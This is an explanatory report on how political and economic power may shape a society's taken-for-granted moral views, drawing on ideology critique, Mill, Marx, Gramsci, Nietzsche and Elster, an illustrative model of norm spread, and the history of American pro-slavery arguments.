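# How political and economic power can bias the moral views a society takes for granted

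## What does it mean to say that power biases a society's morality?

Common-sense morality consists of the moral attitudes that most people in a society hold without feeling a need to defend them, such as the view that parents should feed their children or that borrowers should pay their debts. Philosophers and social scientists have long suspected that some of these attitudes are widespread partly because they benefit people with political or economic power, who have unusual means of shaping what everyone else learns to regard as obvious. If so, a moral view can feel self-evident for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

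Aytac and Rossi (2023), in *Ideology Critique without Morality*, call power self-justifying when it produces the beliefs by which people judge it legitimate. They illustrate this with an invented patriarchal society. Men's power there lasts because most people believe that "father has everyone's best interests at heart", and they believe it because fathers taught it to them. The belief might be true, since some fathers are kind, but Aytac and Rossi are troubled that it comes from the people whose authority is in question. They compare the father to a judge in his own case and to a scholar who referees her own manuscript. The scholar may be the best critic of her work, but an editor would still be reckless to rely on her report.

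### Power, interest and ideology

Political power is the ability to make rules for other people and get them to comply. Economic power is control over things that other people need in order to live or work. *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) sets out the Marxist account of economic power, in which workers are legally free to turn down any particular job but must accept one from some capitalist, because only capitalists control the means of production. Both kinds of power also exist outside governments and firms. Aytac and Rossi count the patriarchal family and the relations between racial groups as power structures, and they note that the right to criticise one's government often does little to open these up to challenge. The father in their example presumably has both kinds of power, since he settles the family's quarrels and controls its money.

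An interest is what a person or group stands to gain or lose from an arrangement, whether or not they think about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) gives the example of a suburban car commuter who votes for a mayor because the mayor praises car culture and promises to cut public transit. Less transit will put more cars on the road and slow the commuter's drive to work, so the vote goes against the commuter's interest even though it expresses how the commuter feels about cars. The same entry quotes the sociologist Göran Therborn, who defined an interest as the most rational course of action in a situation where what counts as gain and loss is already fixed. On that definition, a person's interests depend on which stakes are being considered. A daughter in a patriarchal household has an interest in a share of the inheritance if the stake is property, and an interest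 in keeping her father happy if the stake is a peaceful week at home.

"Ideology" is the hardest of these words to define. Antoine Destutt de Tracy, the French scholar usually credited with coining it, meant a science of ideas that would teach people to notice when their desires were leading them into error. The word later came to mean the ideas themselves, and it now has a neutral and a critical sense. The philosopher Raymond Geuss described both in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), excerpted in Eagleton's anthology *Ideology* (1994). In the broadest neutral sense, a group's ideology includes its beliefs, concepts, attitudes, values and rituals. Every group has an ideology in this sense, and the term implies neither approval nor criticism.

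In the critical sense, the word "ideology" implies blame. Haslanger quotes the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who defines an ideology as a widely held set of beliefs and implicit judgments that misrepresents important social realities and, by doing so, helps to bring about or perpetuate unjust social relations. A somewhat wider definition leaves out the injustice and requires only that a shared set of beliefs and concepts distorts understanding and helps keep a social order in place. The wider definition is useful in practice because a critic can look for ideology in the patriarchal household before settling whether patriarchy is unjust. This report uses "ideology" in that wider sense unless it specifies the neutral one. Other theorists use the word differently. Aytac and Rossi, for instance, keep the neutral sense and write "flawed ideology" where Shelby would just write "ideology".

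### Content, function and origin

Geuss asked what could make a set of beliefs ideological in the critical sense, and sorted the possible answers by whether they concern the beliefs' content, function or origin. This division has become standard, and Bianchin's *Explaining Ideology* begins with it as the common way of defining the subject.

A critic of content objects that the beliefs are false, or that people misunderstand what kind of support the beliefs have. One of Geuss's examples is the self-fulfilling belief. Suppose most people think that the members of some group are lazy and unreliable, treat them accordingly, and so make them lazy and unreliable. The belief now fits the facts, but people are mistaken to use it to justify the treatment that produced those facts. Buchanan and Levinson describe the same loop in sexist beliefs, in which men treat women as inferior, women absorb the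 belief and act on it, and their conduct then seems to confirm it.

Criticizing a belief's function means examining what the belief does, not whether it is true. "Father has everyone's best interests at heart" is a legitimating belief because it makes an existing distribution of power or wealth seem justified. Geuss points out that a belief can prop up rulers without legitimating them. If most people think that the ruling class is strong and ruthless and that resistance is hopeless, they will stay quiet, but hardly anyone would offer that belief as a reason why the rulers deserve to rule. Fear can hold up a regime for a long time without changing anyone's moral views, so obedience alone is weak evidence that power has shaped what people think is right. Geuss's later remark that "ethics is usually dead politics", which Aytac and Rossi quote, concerns legitimation because it describes old power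 relations surviving as moral views that decent people take for granted.

One can also object to how people came to hold a belief, or to their motives for keeping it. Philosophers call this genetic criticism. Cabezas describes it as the complaint that people embrace an ideology because they want to think well of themselves or keep their dominant position, when they should have followed the evidence. An example would be a father who enjoys thinking of his authority as a service to the family. Geuss thought that an unsavoury history should make people examine a belief more carefully than usual, but that it is not in itself a good reason to reject the belief. He imagined someone who cultivates a virtuous habit out of pure narcissism. Recognizing the motive may weaken the person's enthusiasm, but the habit may still be the right one to have. Buchanan and Levinson describe genetic criticism in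 stronger terms, as the claim that understanding how an ideology arises and spreads gives people conclusive reasons to reject it. Geuss's version is much easier to defend. Whether a belief's origin can ever do more than raise suspicion is a separate dispute.

### From cause to fault

Arguments about power and morality often confuse three claims: that power helped cause a norm, that the norm is therefore poorly supported, and that the norm is wrong. A norm that power helped cause can still be well supported, and a poorly supported norm can still be correct.

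Suppose a king wants to stamp out blood feuds because they kill taxpayers and because armed clans threaten his throne. He orders the priests to preach against revenge killing, and two generations later nearly everyone in the kingdom thinks it is wrong. The king's power caused the norm, and his interests explain why he used it. But the people in the towns have watched families destroy each other over an insult. This gives them excellent reasons to condemn revenge killing, and they condemn it for those reasons. The norm is well supported for them, even though they might never have thought about it without the king.

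Villagers in a remote valley that has never known a feud might also condemn revenge killing, but only because their priest told them that God protects the king's peace. If the king had profited from feuds, the priest would have praised revenge and the villagers would have believed him. Their belief is poorly supported, but that does not show that revenge killing is acceptable. Most readers will think the villagers are right by luck.

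Aytac and Rossi make a similar point with two supporters of absolute monarchy. One was indoctrinated in childhood, and the other was persuaded by the argument of Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Exposing the indoctrination discredits one way of arriving at the belief, but it doesn't affect whether Hobbes's argument is sound. Aytac and Rossi also borrow a distinction from epistemology, the theory of knowledge, between having good reasons for a belief and basing the belief on them. In the valley, there are good reasons against revenge killing, but the villagers don't base their belief on them.

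To conclude that a norm is wrong because it suits the powerful, a critic would first have to show that the norm would have spread whatever its merits and that no independent reasons support it. Even then, the norm would only be unsupported, and the critic would still need a positive argument against it. A norm can also be wrong when nobody powerful influenced it, since a society can develop cruel customs that benefit no ruler.

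### Influence, partiality and hypocrisy

Everyone's moral views have causes, and it would be odd to call all of them biased. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), defines bias in the blameworthy sense as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. A referee who favours one team and a judge who favours one race both depart from the norm of impartiality. The definition is too broad, according to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. A referee who misapplies a rule in the same way to both teams makes systematic mistakes, but is incompetent rather than biased. Similarly, people who once concluded from the evidence they had that the sun goes round the earth were wrong but not biased.

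Both objections help clarify what it means to say that power biases a society's moral views. The views must favour the powerful more than the reasons for them justify. It isn't enough for them to be mistaken, even in a regular pattern. A pointless food taboo that burdens rich and poor alike, for example, would not count as this kind of bias.

Some leaning is also harmless or good. Antony (2022) observes that babies are helpless and that people seem to need sustained attention from particular others to flourish, so it is a good thing that parents favour their own children. Antony considers bias objectionable when it distorts the truth or violates ethical impartiality, as racism and sexism do. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a non-pejorative sense of "bias". On either view, the claim that power biases a society's morality is a criticism.

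Teaching is the obvious case of influence without bias. A good mathematics teacher uses her authority to show students how a proof works until they no longer need her word for it. As Aytac and Rossi remark, a student who accepts Pythagoras's theorem mainly because the teacher said so hasn't really grasped it. They add that the teacher may have a self-serving view of her own position in the school and still be reliable about triangles, because the theorem is not about her position. The father, by contrast, is teaching his children about his own position. Patients who cannot check a doctor's reasoning are better placed than those children, since they can at least compare doctors' results with those of faith healers. Much moral upbringing probably falls somewhere in between. Parents who teach a small child to do as adults say are teaching something that protects the child and is also convenient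 for adults, and it would be hard to say how much each contributes to the lesson's popularity.

Power can bias a society's morality without anyone being insincere. A hypocritical father knows that he puts himself first and says the opposite, but Cabezas stresses that a person who adopts an ideology for self-serving reasons need not be aware of them. Children who repeat what their father taught them are not even serving themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of ideology care about failings that are widespread in a group and come from its members' common social situation, and individual bad faith interests them only as a symptom. Evidence that a few rulers were cynical, or that all of them were sincere, would therefore not settle whether a society's morality is biased.

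A more radical view holds that morality is only what the strong say it is, but this would make bias impossible. If a father's word settled what was good for his household, it could never depart from that good. Some social facts do depend on agreement. Haslanger, in a passage that Aytac and Rossi quote, writes that in social life "shared beliefs can make themselves true", and a father whom everybody treats as the authority really is the authority. But the household cannot make it true that he uses his position for everyone's good just by agreeing that he does.

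### Bias with and without moral truth

The meaning of "bias" here depends partly on whether there are moral truths that a society can get wrong. Haslanger thinks there are, and gives the wrongness of slavery and genocide as examples. To an objectivist, who shares this view, a biased morality is like a set of scales that a merchant has rigged to give false readings in his own favour. The objectivist can also criticise a belief that happens to be true, like the one in the valley, because the process that produced it would have served the king's interest whether or not the belief was true. But judging how far a morality departs from the truth requires some idea of what the truth is, and critics usually learned morality in the society they are criticising.

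People who doubt that there are objective moral truths cannot put it this way, but they have other standards to use. One is factual accuracy. Whether father has everyone's interests at heart is largely a question about his motives and conduct, so the claim can be false on any theory of ethics. Another standard comes from Geuss, who suggests that a set of beliefs is a delusion if people keep it only because they do not know what it does or why they hold it. If a daughter stops believing the saying about father when she discovers that it caught on because it stopped children from asking about the inheritance, she has rejected it by her own standards, without appealing to a moral fact. A more practical standard fits the view of Anderson (2015) that moral principles are tools for settling social conflicts, which power and hierarchy can bias. A principle that decides every quarrel for the same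 side, whatever the quarrel is about, seems poorly suited to settling conflicts.

Awkwardly, Geuss's test can give different results for different people. The daughter's sister might learn the same history and keep the belief because she cares more about peace at home than about property, in which case the belief passes the test for her. Geuss himself wondered whether people really hold any beliefs only from motives they could not acknowledge. If there is no objective moral truth, then the charge of bias depends on what particular people would think if they knew more, which is difficult but not impossible to find out. An objectivist who wants to show that power distorted a belief, and not just that the belief benefits the powerful, must also ask what people would have believed if somebody else had been in charge of teaching them.

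## How could the interests of the powerful become everyone's morality?

Rulers can make a rule and punish anyone who breaks it, but getting people to believe in it is harder. The main theories of power and morality differ over how people come to believe in such rules.

### From commands to sincere belief

In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, tells Socrates that justice is "nothing else than the interest of the stronger". He argues that tyrants, aristocrats and democratic majorities all make laws that suit themselves, call obedience to those laws justice, and punish anyone who disobeys. He concludes that justice in every state is whatever serves the government.

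Socrates replies that rulers make mistakes. If subjects ought to obey every law, and some laws hurt the rulers who made them, then justice sometimes requires people to harm the stronger. A bystander called Cleitophon suggests that Thrasymachus could avoid this problem if he meant whatever the stronger *think* is in their interest. Thrasymachus rejects this and says that a ruler who errs is not a ruler in the strict sense at that moment, just as a doctor who gets a case wrong is not then acting as a doctor. This lets Socrates answer that a doctor in the strict sense looks after the patient, and that a true ruler must likewise look after the subjects. Thrasymachus retorts that shepherds also fatten their sheep, but not for the sheep's good.

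Thrasymachus's view is more plausible as a claim about who shapes the rules than as a definition of justice. Cleitophon's version of that claim is better, since people act on what they think will benefit them. But Thrasymachus hardly explains why subjects would come to *agree* that the laws are just. He mentions punishment, which explains why they obey. He also says that people condemn injustice because they are afraid of suffering it, but that fear gives ordinary people their own reason to value justice, whatever the government wants.

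John Stuart Mill thought that people who accepted the morality of the powerful were usually sincere. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that when one class dominates a country, much of the country's morality "emanates from its class interests, and its feelings of class superiority". His examples include the morality between Spartans and the helots who farmed their land as serfs, between princes and subjects, and between men and women. He added that these feelings also affect how members of the ruling class treat one another. A man who spends his days giving orders to servants may start to expect the same deference from his younger brothers. People lower down tend to adopt the likes and dislikes they attribute to their masters or their gods. Mill called this servility selfish but not hypocritical, because it produces "perfectly genuine sentiments of abhorrence". People who burned heretics, for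 example, were really horrified by heresy.

Mill also explained why such a morality feels obvious. He observed that hardly any two countries have settled on the same rules of conduct, yet people in each see no difficulty in deciding what the rules should be. They have grown up with their own rules and believe that feelings are better than reasons on moral questions, so nobody asks for reasons.

Mill saw class interest as only one cause of people's moral views, along with reason, superstition, envy and sympathy. He thought the general interests of society also had a large influence, though mostly through people's sympathies and antipathies. Much of what a dominant class teaches could therefore be good for everyone. Mill says less about how the class teaches it.

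### Who produces the ideas

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argued in the 1840s, in manuscripts that editors later published as *The German Ideology*, that the class that controls material production also controls mental production. Printing and teaching cost money, and writers need something to live on while they write. People without property can have their own ideas, but they have few means of spreading them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ideology describes a stricter theory that grew out of these remarks, the dominant ideology thesis. On this theory, the ruling class forms beliefs that help it keep ruling, perhaps without meaning to, and the classes below remain subordinate because they adopt most of these beliefs.

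Marx and Engels described a division of labour within the ruling class. A few members make their living by perfecting the class's illusions about itself. The rest are busy running things and accept these ideas more passively. The two groups can become quite hostile to each other, but Marx and Engels expected the hostility to end as soon as the whole class was in danger.

Marx and Engels also explained why the morality of a ruling class so rarely mentions that class. A class that wants to take power needs allies, so it has to present its interest as the common interest and put its ideas in universal terms. Honour and loyalty ranked high while aristocrats ruled, and freedom and equality ranked high under the bourgeoisie, the class of merchants and factory owners that displaced them. The universal language can be sincere. Marx noted in the margin that the illusion of a common interest is true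 in the beginning, because a rising class shares many interests with the other classes that are out of power. The belief becomes false once the new rulers have their own position to defend, but by then people have learned it as a truth about mankind.

Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist leader whom Mussolini's government imprisoned in 1926, spent much of his sentence trying to understand why Western Europeans consented to an order that Marxists had expected them to overthrow. He called his answer hegemony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he meant that a class wins consent for its rule by gradually extending its leadership across society, through schools, churches, newspapers and private associations. It falls back on the police and the courts when consent fails.

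In *The Intellectuals*, Gramsci (1949) puts "spontaneous" in quotation marks when he describes the consent of the masses. He thought this consent came historically from the prestige that the dominant group enjoys because of its role in production. If a factory owner provides a town's jobs and evidently knows how to run a factory, people will probably respect the owner's views on raising children too.

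Intellectuals do most of the daily persuading. Gramsci counted managers, technicians and administrators among them, as well as professors, and called them the dominant group's "deputies". In feudal Europe the clergy long had a monopoly of schooling, morality, justice and charity, and shared feudal ownership of land with the aristocracy. Peasants had no comparable group of their own. Gramsci observed that many intellectuals came from peasant families but were recruited by other classes, as when a clever boy learned Latin and became a priest instead of a spokesman for his village.

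To maintain hegemony, the dominant class has to give up some of its immediate interests to win over groups that might otherwise turn against it. Employers might accept a shorter working day, for example, and get a workforce that thinks the system basically fair. Such concessions make hegemony hard to detect. A critic can't just look for norms that favour the rich on every point, because a successful hegemonic morality would contain real concessions to the poor, as would a morality that nobody had rigged. Gramsci also thought that ordinary people's "common sense" was a jumble of religion, folklore and practical wisdom, some of it sound, rather than a tidy doctrine absorbed from above.

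### A morality made by the weak

Friedrich Nietzsche told nearly the opposite story in *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887). In his account, the powerful created the first morality, but it lost out to one created by the people they oppressed. Nobles called themselves good, along with the strength and pride they saw in themselves, and called common people bad, meaning low or contemptible. Oppressed people who could not strike back felt a festering resentment, which Nietzsche called by the French word *ressentiment*, and they took an imaginary revenge by turning the nobles' values upside down. They called the strong evil and the weak good, though the weak were harmless only because they had no choice. Nietzsche called this the slave revolt in morality, and he thought it had begun with Judaism and triumphed through Christianity.

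If Nietzsche was right, a European who finds it obvious that humility is a virtue learned this from the powerless, and theories that trace common-sense morality to the powerful are wrong about the origin of some of its central values. His evidence for the revolt is thin. He relied heavily on the history of words such as the German *schlecht*, which now means "bad" but once meant "plain" or "simple". That is some evidence of how nobles saw commoners, but very little evidence of what commoners did in return. Other history supports him better. Christianity spread for nearly three centuries before a Roman emperor adopted it, and subordinate groups in many times and places have reversed the official ranking of people. The encyclopedia's entry on ideology gives the example of the saying that the last shall be first.

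Nietzsche's story is only a partial exception, because the priests who lead the revolt had rank, leisure and influence over teaching, even where they had no soldiers. Once kings had converted to Christianity, it also suited them for their subjects to learn humility. A value that the weak invented can last because the strong find it useful, so who started a norm, who keeps it going, and whether its history should make anyone doubt it are three separate questions.

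### Elster's objection

The fact that a norm suits the powerful does not prove that this is why people hold it. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected to this inference for years. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, an essay for the London Review of Books, he named functional explanation as one of the "three deadly sins of Marxism". A functional explanation explains a thing by what it does. Buchanan and Levinson illustrate the problem with someone who says that it rained in a forest because the trees needed water. The trees did benefit, but atmospheric conditions caused the rain, and it would have fallen even if no trees had been there.

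Beliefs can benefit the powerful in the same accidental way. Elster suggested that people often generalise wrongly from the part of society they know best. The encyclopedia's entry on ideology illustrates this with a serf who depends on the local lord for protection and concludes that a society without lords would be miserable and violent. This belief is very convenient for lords, but that is not why the serf holds it. The entry objects that Elster gave no examples of real serfs who reasoned this way. That is a fair objection to the suggestion as history, but the example still shows that a belief can be useful to a class without existing because it is useful.

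Elster also complained that functional explanations are too easy, since an ingenious person can find a function for anything. A theorist can say that a government serves factory owners' interests when it cuts their taxes, and that it serves their long-term interest in social peace when it raises them, so no policy could count against the theory. Gramsci's point about concessions can be abused in the same way.

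Elster accepted functional explanations in biology, where natural selection connects a trait's usefulness with its existence. Animals with better eyes leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the eyes. Buchanan and Levinson report that the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation in Marxism by arguing that Marx's central claims require it, but this argument will persuade only people who already accept those claims. A more promising reply is to look for a process like natural selection, deliberate or unintended, that makes beliefs serving the powerful spread and last while other beliefs fade or never catch on. Elster did not oppose this search, and in the same essay he included a theory of how social conditions produce beliefs in his list of the parts of Marxism that deserved further work.

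### From convenience to common sense

Suppose a few families own all the land in a district and everyone else rents from them. People there think that tenants owe their landlords gratitude as well as rent, and that complaining about either is shameful. How might such a norm have taken hold?

Powerful people can come to believe that they deserve what they have through motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence and arguments, usually unawares, so as to reach a conclusion that they want or that their group holds. Suppose a landlord would like to think that he deserves his wealth. When he hears that his grandfather saved a tenant from starving, he accepts the story and repeats it. When he hears that high rents ruined a family, he asks whether the father drank. He does not notice that he is stricter with the second story, and after twenty years he has collected a lot of evidence that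 landlords are benefactors. Mill had something like this in mind when he wrote that nobody admits to himself that his standard of judgment is his own liking. The people around the landlord strengthen his bias, because anyone whose livelihood depends on his goodwill has reason to flatter him. The powerful therefore hear a lot of unreliable testimony about their own virtue.

Tenants can engage in motivated reasoning too, and many would presumably rather think that rent is robbery. Motivated reasoning alone would therefore leave the district with two self-serving moralities. The landlords' version spreads further because they pay the schoolmaster, choose the parson and own the printing press. They can influence what is taught simply by hiring men whose views seem sound to them, without dictating any lessons. The philosopher Jason Stanley, whose argument appears in the encyclopedia's entry on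 ideology, adds that people cannot believe things at will, so those who hear one account from every authority will tend to believe it. The political scientist James Scott was sceptical. He argued that poor people get less schooling and trust experts less, so the official story may do more to keep the elite united than to persuade anyone else. How far subordinate groups accept such norms remains disputed, but even a norm that only landlords believed would matter, because it would let them evict people with a clear conscience.

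Tenants know things that count against the norm, such as what happened to the widow who fell behind with her rent, but they struggle to get a hearing. The philosopher Miranda Fricker pointed out that prejudice can deny people standing as sources of knowledge, and Buchanan and Levinson describe the resulting "credibility deficit" in the case of women. If the gentry in the district believe that tenants are sly, a tenant's complaint sounds like more slyness. Tenants who are afraid of eviction also often do lie to the landlord or play dumb. William Clare Roberts has argued that uncontrolled power encourages such pretence, and that the powerful then conclude that their subordinates are foolish and untrustworthy. As in Geuss's example of the self-fulfilling belief, the landlord has helped to produce the conduct he complains of. All this keeps tenants' testimony out of newspapers and courtrooms,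 but they still have their own experience and can compare notes in the evening when nobody from the big house is listening.

Comparing notes is risky, however. A tenant who says openly that the rents are unjust may lose his lease, or his neighbours may stop visiting him. Mill thought that social penalties such as being shunned were often more formidable than political oppression, because they reach further into the details of life and are harder to escape. He believed that the law restricted people less in England than in most of Europe, but that public opinion perhaps restricted them more.

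Penalties affect beliefs indirectly, by changing what people hear. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for cases where people misrepresent what they want because of pressure from others. If every doubter in the district keeps quiet, each may think he is the only one, and their children will grow up hearing only praise for the landlords. The children can then come to believe sincerely what their parents went along with out of caution. Buchanan and Levinson note Buchanan's observation that the first people to attack an accepted practice tend to be well off and able to withstand exclusion. That is roughly what one would expect if penalties silence everyone else, although historians may also have better records of well-off critics than of poor ones.

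The money of the powerful can also affect which institutions survive, and so which moral views are taught. Suppose a district of landlords and tenants has two chapels. One minister preaches gratitude and the other preaches that God gave the land to everybody, and both are sincere. Landlords leave money to the first chapel, which keeps its roof repaired and its school supplied with books. The second cannot pay its teacher and eventually closes. Children keep learning gratitude at the surviving chapel, which helps keep the landlords rich enough to fund it. A century later every minister in the district preaches gratitude, though perhaps no landlord ever set out to indoctrinate the tenants.

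This loop is the kind of mechanism that Elster said was missing. The norm's effect on the landlords' fortunes helps to explain why people still teach it, and each step in the explanation is something that particular people did. The landlords don't need to conspire, and a conspiracy would be hard to organize. Buchanan and Levinson report an argument by the philosopher Joseph Heath that workers often fail to revolt because revolution requires sacrifice and each of them would rather leave it to the others. Landlords have the same problem, since one who paid for propaganda for his whole class would bear all of the cost and get a small part of the benefit. Motivated reasoning removes this problem because each landlord believes in the norm for his own comfort and gives money to the chapel because he likes the sermons.

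But the mechanism is weaker than it may seem, because landlords support what flatters them, and this can differ from what keeps them in power. A landlord who is sure his tenants are grateful may be astonished when they burn down his barn, and Kuran has argued that rulers seriously underestimate opposition for this reason. Most of the steps therefore favour norms that the powerful *think* are good for them, as in Cleitophon's amendment. Only the survival of institutions depends on a norm's real effects, and that process is slow and easily disrupted. A war or a new religion may determine which chapels close long before the landlords' bequests have any effect.

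The steps explain how a norm spread better than they explain why anyone thought of it. The first chapel might also have survived for another reason, such as its minister visiting the sick. To apply this explanation to a real norm, a historian would have to show that funding depended on the doctrine, and that the norm did worse in similar places where its beneficiaries did not control the schools. Mill thought he saw a pattern of this kind. Where a class had lost its dominance, he wrote, the prevailing morality often showed an impatient dislike of superiority.

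### An illustrative model

The simple arithmetic model below illustrates how much control of teaching could matter. Its numbers do not come from any actual society.

Let *p* be the share of people who accept a norm. Each year a share *m* of the population re-forms its view. A person in this group takes the view from a channel that teaches the norm with chance *w*, and from a channel that teaches its rejection with chance *v*. Otherwise the person copies somebody at random, who accepts the norm with chance *p*. After re-forming their views, a share *w* + (1 − *w* − *v*)*p* of the group accepts the norm, where before it was *p*. Subtracting *p* and multiplying by *m* gives the yearly change for the whole population:

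change in *p* = *m*[*w* − (*w* + *v*)*p*]

Acceptance stops changing when *p* = *w*/(*w* + *v*), and it moves towards that level from wherever it starts. The remaining distance shrinks each year by the fraction *m*(*w* + *v*). In the table, *m* = 0.05, so the average person reconsiders the norm once every twenty years.

| Chance of learning the norm (*w*) | Chance of learning its rejection (*v*) | Acceptance settles at | Years to halve the remaining distance |
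|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 69 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 83% | 115 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 91% | 126 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 91% | 63 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 96% | 26 |

With *w* at 0.10 and *v* at 0.02, only 12% of the people who re-form their views in a given year get them from either channel. The other 88% copy an acquaintance. Copying doesn't affect the level at which acceptance settles, which depends only on the ratio of *w* to *v*. Most people in this society could therefore truthfully say that they picked up the norm from ordinary people around them, even though the landlords' schools determined the outcome.

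Silencing critics enough to halve *v* from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the final level of acceptance to 91%. Building enough schools to double *w* from 0.10 to 0.20 raises it to the same level, but twice as fast. Raising *w* from 0.10 to 0.50 lifts the final level only from 83% to 96%, but has a larger effect on speed. If one person in ten accepts the norm at the start, about 47% accept it after 115 years with *w* at 0.10. With *w* at 0.50, about 53% accept it after 26 years, well within a lifetime.

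The model also suggests that a norm might outlast the people who promoted it because others go on copying one another. If the landlords' channel closes altogether and *v* stays at 0.02, acceptance takes nearly 700 years to fall by half. Real norms are unlikely to be that stable, but the result suggests that acceptance may change little when a regime's schools shut and nobody opens others.

These results assume that the reach of each channel does not depend on what people believe. In the story of the chapels it did, because believers paid for the teaching. Suppose that the reach of the teaching channel is proportional to the number of believers, so that *w* = *kp*, with *k* = 0.10. Acceptance then settles at 1 − *v*/*k*, which is 80% when *v* is 0.02. When *v* rises to 0.10, the norm gradually dies out instead of settling at 50% acceptance, because each lost believer also means less teaching.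 A norm that depends on its own supporters can therefore look secure and still be vulnerable to well-organised critics.

Random copying is another unrealistic assumption. In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill observed that when people rely on the opinion of "the world", they mean the part of it they meet, such as their own party, church or social class. Suppose that landlords and tenants copy only members of their own class, that *v* is 0.02 for both, and that *w*, for the teaching channel, is 0.50 for landlords and 0.02 for tenants. Acceptance of the norm settles at 96% among landlords and 50% among tenants. If nine people in ten are tenants, overall acceptance is about 55%, and a landlord who judged public opinion by his friends would greatly overestimate it. The model also leaves out people who accept the norm in public and reject it in private.

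The formula does not include the norm's merits, so a ban on poisoning wells and a duty to be grateful for one's rent would spread equally well through the same channels. This result follows from the model's assumption that nobody ever examines a norm, and is not a discovery about morality. Suppose instead that people who re-form their views have a further chance *r* of thinking the matter through and getting it right. For a bad norm, *r* adds to the chance of rejection, and acceptance settles at *w*/(*w* + *v* + *r*). With *w* and *r* both at 0.10 and *v* at 0.02, acceptance of a bad norm falls from 83% to 45%, while a good norm, for which *r* adds to the chance of acceptance, reaches 91%. If *w* is 0.50, though, the bad norm still reaches 81%.

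Whether the interests of the powerful become everyone's morality depends a lot on how often and how well people judge norms for themselves. This probably varies with the norm. Tenants can tell from experience whether landlords forgive late rent, but it is much harder for them to check whether the landlords have a right to the land.

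## What does the history of slavery show about interest and moral belief?

Scholars of power and morality have studied slavery more than any other case. Slaveholders had fortunes at stake, they wrote down their moral arguments at length, and hardly anyone now thinks they were right. They governed some societies but were only one lobby among several in others, so historians can make some of the comparisons needed to test whether interest shaped moral belief.

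### From "necessary evil" to "positive good"

Many leaders of the American Revolution owned slaves and admitted that slavery was wrong. In 1820 Thomas Jefferson compared it to holding a wolf by the ear, saying that white Americans could neither keep their grip nor safely let go. People who thought like this called slavery a necessary evil. In *Reconstructing Racism*, Grynaviski and Munger (2017) describe how white Southerners came to defend it as an ideal instead. They argue that racism was useful to slaveholders because it protected their property rights in other people and let them explain, to themselves and to outsiders, how a good person could own slaves. Although the two comparisons contradict each other, a slaveholder could liken Black people to children, which made owning them seem a form of care, or to cattle, which made it seem that he owed them no more than a farmer owes his herd.

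Cotton greatly increased slaveholders' financial interest in slavery. American output grew from a few thousand bales in 1790 to around four million in 1860. Virginia grew little cotton, but its planters could sell slaves to the states that did. In August 1831 an enslaved preacher named Nat Turner led a rebellion in Virginia, and the frightened legislature debated a plan to send all slaves born after 1840 to Africa. Grynaviski and Munger note that the plan had broad support, including from newspapers and the slave-owning governor, but it failed. In 1832 Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, published an attack on the plan, estimating that slaves made up about a third of the state's wealth. Within five years of the debate, opponents of slavery had largely disappeared from Southern politics.

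John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good". He argued that in every wealthy society one part of the population had lived on the labour of another, and that a sick old slave was better off than a pauper in a European poorhouse. James Henry Hammond, also from South Carolina, told the Senate in 1858 that every society needs a class to do its drudgery. He thought the North's wage labourers were slaves too, but that nobody was obliged to feed them. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued that most workers, even white ones, would be better off with masters. Most white Southern families owned no slaves, so politicians who wanted their votes had good reason not to repeat Fitzhugh's claim about white workers.

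Economic interest only roughly explains the timing. The cotton boom began in the 1790s, but the new doctrine did not sweep the South until the 1830s, after Turner's rebellion and the rise of a Northern movement for immediate abolition. Fear and wounded pride probably contributed as well as money. The historian Larry Tise also found many of the doctrine's arguments in earlier British and Northern writers. Cotton can help explain why white Southerners took up these arguments so eagerly, but not who first thought of them.

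Some people also appeared to agree only because they kept quiet. In 1835 a committee of citizens in Nashville had a theology student named Amos Dresser flogged for carrying antislavery publications. Anyone who heard about this had a reason to keep quiet, whether or not Calhoun's arguments persuaded them.

Comparing legislators within one state gives better evidence, because they lived under the same laws and read the same Bible. Bateman and Schickler (2023), in *Deeper Roots*, examined votes from before the Civil War on slavery and the rights of free Black people. They report on the blog Broadstreet that Virginia legislators from districts with more slaves were less willing to consider an abolition plan and more likely to support restricting free Black people from learning to read and write. Votes are an imperfect guide to belief, since a legislator with slave-owning constituents might have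 voted this way whatever he thought. But the pattern is what one would expect if interest shaped what people were prepared to defend.

### Arguments that slaveholders could absorb

Abolitionists had arguments that now look overwhelming. Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, found that these arguments did little to move slavery's defenders in the United States. Her examples include the Golden Rule, role reversal and the search for consistent principles, all of which moral philosophers still use.

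Under the Golden Rule, people should treat others as they would want others to treat them. Slaveholders accepted the rule but disputed what it required. Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, argued in 1822 that a father may want his son to obey him, but this does not oblige the father to obey his son. On Furman's reading, the rule required a master to be the kind of master he would want if he were a slave, but did not require him to free his slaves.

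Role reversal means imagining oneself in someone else's place. Benjamin Franklin tried a version of it in 1790, when he published a speech by an invented Algerian official who defended the enslavement of Christians with the arguments a Georgia congressman had just used to defend American slavery. A reader who believed Africans were suited to slavery and Europeans were not could enjoy the joke and dismiss the comparison. A slaveholder who imagined himself enslaved with his own education and ambitions could say his slaves were not like that, and if he instead imagined having the childlike mind he attributed to them, he could conclude that he would want a kind master.

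Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for the process of adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Anderson observes that this process did not clearly favour the abolitionists, because many white abolitionists shared authoritarian, biblical and racist premises with their opponents. Someone who believed that God had put husbands over wives, that the Bible permitted slavery and that Black people were inferior could quite easily fit slavery into these beliefs, and might have had to give up more of them to reject it.

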